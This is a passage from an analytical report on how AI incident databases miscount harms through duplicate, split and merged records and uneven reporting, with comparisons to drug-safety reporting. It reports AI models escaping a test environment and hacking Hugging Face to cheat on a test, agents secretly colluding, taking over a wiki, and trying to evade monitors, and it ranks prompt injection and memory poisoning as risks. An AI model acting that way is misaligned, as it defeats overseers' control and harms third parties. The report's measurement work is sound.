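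This step can split one event into two or merge separate events. A summary of a crash might mention a road, a tree and two deaths, while a summary of the resulting trial mentions a jury, damages and a car company. The trial could then score closer to other trials than to its own crash, and if the crash ranks eleventh, the model never receives it. This is more likely for common harms such as celebrity investment scams, because AIM may hold dozens of similar events. The summaries also date from the day AIM added each event, so an older summary would lack a victim's name that emerged later. Two scams that use the same celebrity and script may also look like one event even if they had different victims. The OECD gives no error rate for this step.

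AIM's coverage of a cyberattack in July 2026 is an example of a split event. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. AIM recorded this on 21 July in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). A week later it added a second record, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), which lists four more platforms as targets. The additional targets are worth knowing about, but they belong in the original record.

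The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), dated 23 August, covers the same attack again and adds models from Meta and Anthropic and an investigation by the state of Alabama. It therefore splits one event across records and merges several others into one. Deleting it would remove the repeated account of the attack, but also the new cases.

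A record from 31 August, the OECD's *AI Agents Secretly Collude and Attack Systems, Prompting Global Cybersecurity Warnings* (2026), combines misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents, apparently including the same episode, with a warning from over 100 technology companies about AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure. The model that labelled it an incident treated the warning as further confirmation that harm had occurred, although a warning about future attacks is weak evidence of past harm. Anyone counting these four records as four incidents would count the Hugging Face attack at least three times.

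### Seventy-seven records and three cases

Mengesha and colleagues measured how much such faults can matter for one kind of harm. They searched AIM and AIID for records from 2024 and 2025 to find out how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when American users seek support.

The researchers narrowed their AIM search to American incidents that involved chatbots or content generation and led to death, physical injury or psychological harm. They found 77 full matches for 2025. Many covered lawsuits over the same deaths, or described a general tendency of chatbots to respond badly. After they removed composites and duplicates, three individual cases remained, involving four harms in total.

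AIID produced only 12 matches for 2025, but a language model estimated that those records contained between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in total. Six of the records described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three described safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful answers. The other three were composites: a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a survey of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide. OpenAI's statement and the survey account for almost the whole estimate.

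The choice of what to count changes the apparent trend far more than the choice of database does.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records in AIM | 8 | 77 | almost 10 times |
| Individual cases in AIM | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Matching records in AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated harms in AIID | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |

The 5,000-fold increase is an artefact. The 2024 records describe two people who died by suicide, while OpenAI's statement describes a population of users with suicidal thoughts. Such a user may get a good answer from a chatbot, so the number of these users is closer to a measure of exposure (E) than to a count of harmful conversations. Adding it to the number of harms therefore mixes exposure into the count.

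The tenfold rise in AIM's records does not show that incidents rose tenfold. Each of the 77 records looks like an ordinary incident, but a death that leads to a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement can produce a record at each stage. Dividing 77 by three would not give a reliable value for d, because some of the 74 extra records were composites that did not describe a separate case.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that harms are so under-reported that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms. Setting F aside, the number of records stays below the number of harmful events as long as p × d is less than 1. If the press covers one harmful chatbot conversation in 100,000, this condition holds even if each covered conversation produces dozens of records. It fails for events that reporters rarely miss. For example, if nearly every fatal crash of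 a driverless taxi reaches the news and each produces two records, the database will show almost twice as many crashes as happened.

### Events without clear edges

Better software would merge the Hugging Face records, but some events have no obvious correct count. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. AIID records the scandal as one incident. Paeth and colleagues explain that it is unclear when the algorithm became part of the decisions or when the harm ended, since families fell into debt and many children went into foster care.

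One record is enough for a reader who wants to know what went wrong. A researcher comparing the number of people harmed by benefit algorithms and by chatbots needs a record for each family, or at least a count of families in the single record. The unclear dates also complicate annual charts, because the people making them have to assign several years of harm to one year or spread it out by some rule.

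In AIID's incident 711, America's road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened a new investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Counting the investigation as another crash would be wrong, because it injured nobody and the accidents behind it may already have their own records. But leaving it out could lose crashes that appear nowhere else. Paeth and colleagues note that reports of such crashes often lack the technical details that would distinguish one from another, so an editor may be unable to separate them into individual incidents.

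Disinformation campaigns have the same problem at a larger scale. AIID has one record of Russian campaigns that used AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine, and a separate one of a deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. The editors create a separate record for a single fake if there is enough reporting on it, and otherwise describe the campaign as a whole. The number of records therefore depends partly on whether journalists wrote about individual videos or the operation behind them, and one video could count towards both kinds of record.

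### Tens of thousands of agent incidents

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving the companies' most advanced models. Mills attributes this much larger number to unnamed sources, not to either company.

The incidents are cases where a model did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a closed test environment, hijacking a website or trying to get around a monitor. They include both failed and successful attempts, from internal testing and the real world. In some tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most incidents had caused no known real-world harm.

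The same behaviour gives a tiny number if the unit is a disclosed episode. Ten days before Mills's article, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported the company's latest disclosures, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) added four more in October. A single episode can contain thousands of actions. In what OpenAI calls the "wiki incident", researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026), and OpenAI counts them all as one incident.

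Mills takes the number as a sign that the problem is orders of magnitude more complex than the public knows. The investigations may well support that, but the number alone can't, because it counts something different from the public disclosures. It also depends on how much testing companies do. If a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of 400,000 test runs, the company has 20,000 incidents to examine. Doubling the number of runs would give it 40,000 with no change in the model. Under AIID's rules, an escape attempt that a built-in safeguard stopped would usually not count even as near harm.

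*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for agents, sets stricter rules. It defines a record as one disclosed event, campaign, coordinated advisory or distinct vulnerability, never as an article or a victim. It combines all reports of the same event and gives a campaign one record however many posts or files the campaign produced, so the wiki episode would presumably count once. If attackers later exploit a vulnerability that already has a record, the attack gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question about actual harm.

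These rules make the total reproducible, but it doesn't measure how many people AI agents have hurt. A campaign with 20,000 victims counts the same as an agent that wiped one company's database. The registry separately records whether harm occurred, which it did in only 184 of 487 records. Most of the others describe vulnerabilities that researchers found and reported, or attacks they demonstrated themselves.

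### Variants of a known incident

AIID can't give every repeat of a harm, such as a biased translation, its own full record, because each new incident takes an editor's time and leads to further research and classification. McGregor and colleagues proposed in 2022 that AIID's editors should instead attach repeated cases to a known incident as "variants", which have the same causes, produce similar harms and involve the same AI systems.

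Suppose a translation service turns a sentence about a doctor of unspecified sex into one about a man. AIID can document the problem in detail once, then add further examples as variants with much less work. These records give an engineer the information she needs to fix the service.

Unlike duplicates, variants are separate events. If the service mistranslates ten people's sentences, ten harmful events have happened, and a researcher who removes nine of them as duplicates will underestimate the harm. Counting only incident numbers causes the same underestimate, because variants are listed under the original incident's number. The variant system is therefore a deliberate form of merging, which is harmless if the database shows how many variants each incident has and users include them in their counts.

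The definition also requires editors to know the cause. One Tesla may brake suddenly on a motorway, while another may mistake the moon for a yellow traffic light. Both failures involve the same company's driver assistance, but they may have different causes and need different repairs. Without the technical details, an editor can only guess whether a new crash is a variant.

### Linking reports automatically

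In *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), Russo, Orlando and colleagues tested whether software could help AIID's editors match new articles to existing incidents. They used a copy of the database from October 2024, which had 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, an average of about 4.7 reports per incident.

Russo and colleagues' software joins the title and description of a report into one text and does the same for every incident. It removes common words and stray characters, converts each text into a list of numbers, and ranks the incidents by cosine similarity to the report. Russo and colleagues trained several models on three-quarters of the data and tested them on 475 reports. They mainly measured how often the correct incident ranked in the top three.

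| Method | Correct incident in the top three |
|---|---|
| Matching words (BM25) | 58.4% |
| Matching words, with extra search terms written by a language model | 70.4% |
| Best model that reads a report and an incident together | 66.6% |
| Best model that compares lists of numbers | 98.2% |
| The same model, using titles only | 77.2% |

One of the paper's examples helps explain the gap between titles and full texts. A robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one headline, 54 workers received treatment, and according to another, 24 went to hospital. Someone who saw only the headlines might think they described different accidents, but the full articles give the same warehouse, date and very unusual cause.

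At 98.2 per cent, the software would leave the right incident out of the top three for about nine of the 475 reports, which is good enough to give an editor a useful shortlist. The test doesn't show that software could safely replace the editor, because every report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the software never had to recognise a new event. Given an article about yesterday's warehouse accident, it would still return a ranked list of old incidents. Recognising new events would require a minimum score for a match, which Russo and colleagues do not test.

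The test was probably also easier than real editing, because AIID's editors write incident descriptions from the reports, and some descriptions may borrow from the articles that the software had to match. The test also treated the editors' past decisions as the correct answers, so if they had split one event into two incidents, software that reproduced the split would score as correct.

Performance probably improves as the database grows, though less consistently than Russo and colleagues conclude. In their five-stage test, the share of correct matches in the top three rose from 92.1 to 95.3 per cent overall, but it fell to 88.3 per cent at the third stage.

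### Pooling several databases

Researchers who study a narrow subject often combine databases to find enough cases. This adds duplicates, because the same event can appear in more than one database as well as more than once within each. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) gives totals of 905 incidents for AIAAIC and 657 for AIID in May 2024. Even if neither database contained duplicates, the two together could hold from 905 to 1,562 distinct events, depending on how much they overlap.

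The records are hard to match because the databases have different fields and define an event differently. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes AIAAIC's definition, which describes a sudden event that "becomes public" as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. If a harm stayed hidden for years, AIAAIC's event might therefore begin when the scandal broke, while AIID's might begin when the harm did. Several split records in AIM could then correspond to one record in AIID and to part of a broader controversy in AIAAIC.

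*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID, and excludes duplicates. AIM gives full dates, while the other two sources give only a year, and in one case a range of years, so dates help little in finding duplicates. AIM supplies 86 per cent of the incidents. If some of its events were still split across several entries, children whose cases led to long lawsuits would count more in the results than children whose cases made the news once.

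Some pooled collections mix different units on purpose. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) builds an index from AIID's incidents, companies' reports of misuse they stopped, and lawsuits. The index could count one death twice, as an incident and as a lawsuit, and it counts a thwarted scam as if it were comparable to either. The paper describes the index as a "very noisy signal" of how often advanced AI goes wrong or nearly does.

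Kumar and colleagues give a fuller account of how they counted incidents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Software proposed links between candidates that shared an identifier, a source, a quotation, a company and date, or a similar title, and a curator checked each link. They merged 115 candidates, nearly one in five, which left the registry's 487 records. They also published the link from each candidate to its final record, so readers can recount the incidents under a different rule.

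Removing duplicates did not make the remaining records independent. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 75 originally came from a single website. Excluding those 75 raises the share of records with actual harm from 24 to 31 per cent.

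## Which harms reach the databases and which do not

Even a database with no duplicates or false attributions would hold only the harms that someone noticed, reported and submitted. The inclusion probability p, the chance that a harmful event enters the database, differs greatly between kinds of harm.

### Six steps from harm to record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it (attribution), and make a record that survives (recording). That record must reach a person who reports it (disclosure), the database must pick up the report (capture), and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

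Two of their examples sit at opposite ends of the scale: a fatal self-driving car crash, and a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The table sketches how each might fare.

| Step | Fatal self-driving crash | Biased credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A pedestrian is dead. | Each applicant sees one refusal and no pattern. |
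| Attribution | Everyone knows that software was driving. | Applicants blame their income or the bank. |
| Recording | Police write a report, and the car stores its data. | The bank stores thousands of separate decisions, then deletes them. |
| Disclosure | A regulator investigates in public. | The bank has no reason to publish, and no applicant can afford to sue. |
| Capture | Dozens of English-language articles appear. | A local newspaper might print one column. |
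| Scope | A death clearly counts as harm. | The column may not mention an AI system. |

Write s₁ for the share of harmful events that pass the first step, s₂ for the share of those that also pass the second, and so on. Then

**p = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅ × s₆**

Nobody has measured these six shares for any kind of AI harm, so the following figures are only an illustration. They assume 1,000 harmful events of each kind and the same pass rate at every step.

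| Events that pass each step | Events recorded | Records from 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 262 |
| 70% | 12% | 118 |
| 40% | 0.4% | 4 |

If the share of events that passes each step fell from 80 to 70 per cent, the change would be hard to notice at any single step, but over six steps it would remove more than half the records. A harm with an 80 per cent chance of passing each step would produce, on average, 64 times as many records as an equally common harm with a 40 per cent chance. If only 100 events of the second kind happened, there would be about a two in three chance that the database held none of them, and a reader could easily mistake their absence for evidence of safety.

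Harms are most likely to reach the databases when they are sudden, novel and obviously connected to AI, and when they happen to an identifiable person who speaks English and is willing to talk. Slow harms, and harms that show up only in statistics about many people, are the least likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues inferred this ordering from how reports arise and did not measure it. Jiao and colleagues make a similar judgement about their records of harm to children. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot, for instance, rarely produces an event that anyone could report on a particular day. Every incident in their records came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none includes a child's own account.

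In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimate how many harms the databases miss. They used OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use to calculate that American users had about 2.4 million harmful conversations of this kind in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. AIID has two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025, or roughly 0.8 and 3 records per million such conversations.

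The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. If it is roughly correct, harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold while records rose sixfold, so most of the increase in records came from better coverage of each harm. The exact proportion is unreliable because there were only two records in 2024.

Companies rarely disclose AI incidents publicly themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 recorded incidents with the filings of the companies involved to the US securities regulator. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 per cent, in those filings. They may have told other authorities privately, but such reports don't reach a public database. Usually a victim, lawyer, researcher or journalist has to bring a harm to light.

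### Homicide, stroke and the newspapers

The idea that news coverage distorts people's sense of danger is much older than AI incident databases. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, which cause of death in each of 106 pairs killed more Americans, and by how much. The pairs were drawn from a list of 41 causes.

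Stroke killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per cent of the League members chose stroke as the more common cause of death. On average, the students thought deaths from accidents were 25 times as common as deaths from stroke. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but most students thought tornadoes killed more.

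Lichtenstein and colleagues connected these errors to the "availability" heuristic, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's term for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Dramatic deaths are easy to recall and get disproportionate publicity, unlike "quiet killers." In a later experiment, participants told to avoid the bias still could not correct for it.

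In 1979, Barbara Combs and Slovic examined the newspapers themselves. According to a passage quoted in *Charting Death*, a web project on the same subject, they found about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long. Disease killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide, according to the same passage, but the ratio is about 92 in the national rates that Lichtenstein and colleagues used. Even at the lower ratio, a homicide received about 280 times as many articles as a death from disease.

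Recent news coverage is still out of proportion to deaths. The Annenberg School for Communication describes a study by Isch, who searched 823,406 articles that major American outlets published between 1999 and 2020 for 14 causes of death. Heart disease received one article for every 323 deaths, while terrorism received 36 articles for every death, more than 11,000 times as many per death.

Researchers can check newspaper coverage of these causes of death against death certificates. AI harms have no equivalent register, so a database built from news inherits the selection made by the news, and researchers have nothing to correct it against. Someone who judges AI risks by the number of records is also relying on the examples that happen to be available, as people do when they judge risks from memory.

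### Which AI risks journalists cover

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares coverage of AI risks across countries and across American outlets with different political leanings. Its dataset contains 31,252 English-language articles published from January 2022 to October 2024 by outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. A language model identified 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI and sorted those effects into seven categories.

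Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6 per cent of these articles in South Africa and 25.1 per cent in Israel. Discrimination and toxic content ranged from 15.5 per cent in India to 25.9 per cent in Israel. Differences between countries were statistically significant for every category except privacy and security. Risks from people's interaction with AI, such as relying on it too much or losing autonomy, had the lowest overall share, at 9.3 per cent. These harms are mostly slow, so their low share fits the funnel, but nobody knows how common they are.

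Differences between outlets within the United States are stronger evidence of biased selection than differences between countries, because the outlets were all covering the same country, whereas harms may differ from one country to another. Discrimination and toxic content featured in 36.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9 per cent from left-leaning ones. Left-leaning outlets gave more attention to socioeconomic and environmental risks, which featured in 36.7 per cent of their articles, compared with 25.7 per cent of those from right-leaning outlets.

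Outlets also covered different stories within the same category. Right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning ones reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour. An analyst who counted both as "discrimination" would learn little about either kind of incident.

Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had identified. The rest had disappeared or required payment or registration, so the sample leans towards free news. Right-leaning outlets supplied only 5.8 per cent of the American articles. The study also counts articles about risks that have not materialised, so its percentages do not measure the share of real harms that journalists report. Most of the gaps it found are less than twofold. Gaps of that size would matter little if journalism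 were the only filter, but gaps multiply across steps, and in the illustration a twofold gap at each of six steps produces the 64-fold difference.

### Harm to workers in two trackers

In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) tested whether a policymaker could use AIM and AIID to learn about AI's effects on workers. He searched AIM for American incidents from January 2023 to August 2024 tagged as affecting workers, and found 600, with 6,744 news reports. AIM classed 35 per cent of these incidents as "future threats", meaning harm that had not happened, compared with 25 per cent of all incidents in the database.

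The incidents affecting workers were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where they concerned copyright, personal data and the use of performers' likenesses. Ledford thinks reliance on news probably overrepresents such industries. He notes that the Hollywood strikes attracted heavy reporting regardless of how much AI exposed each industry's workers to harm. A film star's dispute over a digital double is more likely to make the news than a warehouse worker's software-set targets rising every month, because it involves a famous person and a strike.

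AIID had no tag for workers, so Ledford searched the text of its 721 incidents for words such as "hiring", "workplace" and "compensation". He read the results and kept 57 incidents in which AI had already affected people's work, about 8 per cent of the database. All six incidents found with "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 found with "compensation" were. Articles often mentioned labour only in passing, even when the incident plainly involved it, so a text search can miss relevant incidents that are in the database.

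Ledford had no independent measure of how much AI harms workers in each industry, so the overrepresentation of entertainment is a plausible inference, not a measured result. His AIM data also predate the November 2024 switch to language models, and the current system may tag workers differently.

### The effect of who is looking

After journalists decide which harms to cover, a small group of volunteers and editors selects the articles that enter AIID. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of AIID's 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. Most found their articles by chance, though some ran keyword alerts or used software to search in other languages.

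Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that AIID held in March 2025. They conclude that the sample is not representative of AI harms, partly because its reports come almost exclusively from English-language media. They also found that the number of reports on an incident, which ranged from 1 to 58, was a poor measure of public interest. One prolific submitter described ending the search for reports when new articles added nothing interesting or time ran out.

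Individual contributors' interests can also create clusters of records. Seven incidents involved police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect this focus partly reflects the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports. Police forces may well have had trouble with ShotSpotter more often than with other tools, but we can't tell from the number of records.

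Atherton's searches for Balkan incidents in early 2026 show how much one person's effort can change the totals. Twelve of the 109 incidents that AIID added between February and April came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Nine were scam advertisements with faked celebrities or doctors, and three were political. Removing these twelve changes which kinds of harm appear most common.

| Group of incidents | All new records | Without the 12 Balkan records |
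|---|---|---|
| Scams with faked media | 22 | 13 |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 13 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Sexual abuse with synthetic images | 11 | 11 |

Scams lead clearly in the full list, but without the Balkan records they only tie with political misinformation. This comparison is a simplification, since Atherton would presumably have found other incidents if he had spent the time elsewhere. The searches also improved the database by adding real harms to Croatian victims that it had missed. But ten of the twelve events happened before 2026, seven of them in 2024, so a chart of incidents by year would show more incidents in 2024 after the searches than before them.

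Databases take in fewer reports when less effort goes into collecting them. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, found that AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, and attributed the dip to limited data collection, not to fewer incidents. They also found that reports had shifted from robots to software, and interpreted this as a change in journalists' focus. AIID's data alone cannot show whether such changes come from journalists, data collectors or the technology itself.

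Public attention also makes reporting rates drift over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the loss of coverage is a much larger effect, but does not measure either. Drug safety specialists have long dealt with a similar problem, which they call stimulated reporting.

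### When experts and incidents disagree

If databases capture some dangers far better than others, their ranking of risks should differ from rankings made in other ways. Lambros and Wilson (2026) make one such comparison in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. OWASP is a software security non-profit, and its list ranks the main security risks of applications built on large language models. Lambros and Wilson help lead the project that produces the list.

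For the expert ranking, about 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks by importance. For the incident ranking, language models sorted 6,639 incidents into the same 20 categories, and a statistical model adjusted the counts for known sorting errors. Of these, 6,297 incidents came from public lists of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC. The comparison excludes three risks because nearly all their incidents came from one of these two kinds of source.

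For the remaining 17 risks, the two rankings had a weighted kappa of 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Weighted kappa penalises large differences in rank more than small ones. The 90 per cent interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with anything from slightly worse than chance to moderate agreement. The two rankings differed most on five risks.

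| Risk | Expert rank | Incident rank (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: hostile instructions that override a model's own | 1 | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning: planting false material in a model's stored memory | 4 | 16 (6–20) |
| Attacks through the interface that connects a model to its tools | 7 | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) |
| Deliberate use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 (3–15) |

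This result does not show which ranking is right. The experts scored importance, while incident counts measure how often an attack enters the public record, so a rare but severe attack may deserve first place. Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low among incidents because companies defend against it well. It could equally rank low because successful attacks stay secret. The experts may foresee a real danger in memory poisoning, or they may worry about it only because it is new.

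Misinformation's second place in the incident ranking depends on AIAAIC's news-based records, and Lambros and Wilson did not check how accurately the models had sorted those records. The misinformation category also overlaps with the use of models as weapons, since a political deepfake could belong to either.

Even close agreement between the two rankings would have proved little, because security experts read about published incidents, so both rankings could have the same gaps in coverage. Deciding which ranking is more accurate would require a third kind of evidence, such as attacks found by monitoring a random sample of systems.

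### Do the gaps matter?

Defenders of the databases can fairly reply that nobody claimed they were a representative sample. Atherton calls AIID's records a snapshot of public reporting and only a fraction of what happens. In *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, Our World in Data similarly says it doesn't expect newspaper coverage to match the true distribution of deaths. Vivid cases may also be the severe ones, in which case the missing records would matter less than their number suggests.

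This reply is sound for the engineers and product managers AIID was meant to help, and for severe events that almost always become public, such as deaths caused by driverless taxis in a large American city. The chatbot figures also give it some support. Half of AIID's matching records for 2025 covered individual cases, while most of the estimated 4 million harmful conversations presumably ended without physical injury. A researcher interested only in deaths would miss a much smaller share of cases than the overall inclusion probability implies.

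The reply fails when someone compares the totals. Charting incidents by type or year assumes that each kind of harm was equally likely to be recorded, even if a disclaimer appears beneath the chart. A stable bias can cancel out in comparisons over time, but AIID's searches and intake have changed.

Vividness also does not reliably indicate severity. The same batch of 109 records includes several suicides, along with a Chinese chatbot that insulted a user, an Australian supermarket's chatbot that told customers stories about its angry mother, and a South Korean broadcast whose translated subtitles contained profanity. Severity cannot explain the difference in coverage between heart disease and terrorism, because both are measured in deaths.

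Severity per victim understates a harm that is spread over many people. AIID records the case of an Ohio man who authorised $20,000 in charges after a deepfake of Elton John deceived him. If a biased credit model cost 100,000 borrowers an extra $200 each, their combined loss would be $20 million, a thousand times as much, but none of them would have lost enough to interest a reporter.

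## What drug-safety reporting has learned about the same errors

Regulators have collected reports of suspected harm from medicines for more than half a century. Their databases have much the same faults as AI incident databases, but specialists in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale, have measured several of these faults. Regulators need the reports because trials miss some harms. In *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) point out that trials before approval are too small to detect very rare reactions, often exclude vulnerable patients, and may end before slow harms appear.

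### From patient to database

Most reports are spontaneous, meaning that they come from people who suspected a medicine of doing harm, not from a systematic search for cases. For example, a woman in the United States who develops a rash two days after starting an antibiotic can report it through the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) MedWatch programme or tell the manufacturer, which must forward the report. According to Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*, manufacturers send an "expedited" report when the outcome was serious and the product's labelling does not describe the reaction.

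On 11 March 2026, the FDA moved the data from its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) to the new Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). AEMS also replaces separate systems for vaccines and for animal drugs and foods, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. Nearly all published research on the American reports still uses the name FAERS.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of drug-safety reports from national programmes. In January 2026, VigiBase held 44 million reports from 160 countries.

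A usable report needs an identifiable patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and a reaction. An article warning that antibiotics cause too many rashes would fail this test because it describes no patient. Most composite records in AI databases would fail it too.

The mix of reporters differs between countries. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, found that consumers sent 53 per cent of reports in FAERS, the US database, and physicians sent 25 per cent. These figures exclude COVID-19 vaccines and reports that didn't identify the kind of reporter. In Japan's database, physicians sent 71 per cent and consumers 7 per cent. A reaction that patients notice but doctors think trivial could therefore seem more common in the United States than in Japan, even if it isn't.

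The FDA does not require proof that a drug caused the reported event, and many reports lack the detail needed to judge whether it did. The agency also does not receive a report of every event. Publicity and a product's time on the market affect whether people report, and a consumer and a manufacturer may both report the same case. For these reasons, the FDA says, nobody can use the data to calculate how often a reaction occurs. According to an archived FDA page, the data alone also do not indicate how safe a drug is.

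### How many reactions go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had used intensive data collection to find adverse reactions. This made it possible to work out what share of those reactions had never reached a spontaneous reporting system. The median share was 94 per cent, so the inclusion probability p was about 0.06.

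Multiplying the number of reports by 17 would be an unreliable correction for this, because the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 per cent, which would put the right multiplier anywhere from about 6 to 50. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting*, a 2017 study, found an even wider range within one database. It compared reports in FAERS with the number of reactions expected from each drug's use and known side effects. For statins, which lower cholesterol, people had reported between 0.01 and 44 per cent of the expected events, depending on the reaction. For some other drugs, the figure exceeded 100 per cent, which suggests that duplicates, false attributions or a poor estimate of the expected number had inflated it.

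Severe reactions are not reliably reported more often than others. In five general-practice studies, the median share that went unreported was 95 per cent for all reactions and 80 per cent for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was 95 per cent even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches. Although doctors can recognise this condition, only 4 per cent of 674 episodes over six years were reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, 72 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. An AI incident database may therefore not contain most of the severe cases.

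Underreporting persists even where the law requires reports. Swiss health professionals must report serious reactions, including any that put a patient in hospital. *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* (Weber, Bartel and colleagues, 2026) examines four hospitals that had sent the regulator an average of 18 reports a year. The researchers searched the hospitals' diagnosis codes for signs of a drug reaction, read 814 patients' files, and identified 200 admissions that a drug had probably caused. They extrapolate to roughly 500 such admissions a year, so the hospitals had been reporting fewer than 4 per cent.

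Screening a file took a median of one minute, and reporting a confirmed case took eight. At that pace, the four hospitals could report all 500 cases with a combined total of about 100 hours of work a year. The low reporting rate seems to have resulted less from the difficulty of each report than from relying on busy people to remember to report. The study also depended on a kind of data that AI researchers lack. Swiss hospitals code every admission for other purposes, and some of those codes indicate that a drug caused the problem.

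### Time on the market

In 1984, J. C. P. Weber described how British doctors reported reactions to a class of anti-inflammatory painkillers. Reports rose for about two years after a drug's launch and then declined. Many later authors treated this "Weber effect" as a general law that applied to any new drug.

*The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) tested the law using 334,984 reports on 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010. Most of the drugs did not show the predicted peak. Reports typically increased for three quarters and then stayed roughly level. Of the drugs with enough later data to test, 20 had a statistically significant trend in reports after the second year, and the trend was downward for only six of them.

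The study had no figures for how many people took each drug, a large gap that its authors acknowledge. If a drug draws 100 reports a quarter while its users grow from 10,000 to 100,000, the count stays flat while reports per user fall by 90%. The study does cite another that accounted for use and also found no Weber effect. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., a company that analysed such reports commercially and had an interest in the reports being reliable. *Diverging Safety Signals* found the pattern in one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. The effect evidently occurs sometimes, but nobody can assume it for a given drug.

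The two-year peak in Weber's original work may have resulted from British guidelines at the time, which asked doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for their first two years. Weber also wrote that the decline after the peak came from fewer reports of mild or trivial reactions, while doctors kept reporting serious ones at a fairly constant rate. If journalists behave similarly, stories about chatbots that swear at customers will become rare long before stories about deaths do, and the average recorded incident will grow more severe even if the technology stays the same.

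### Eltroxin and the television news

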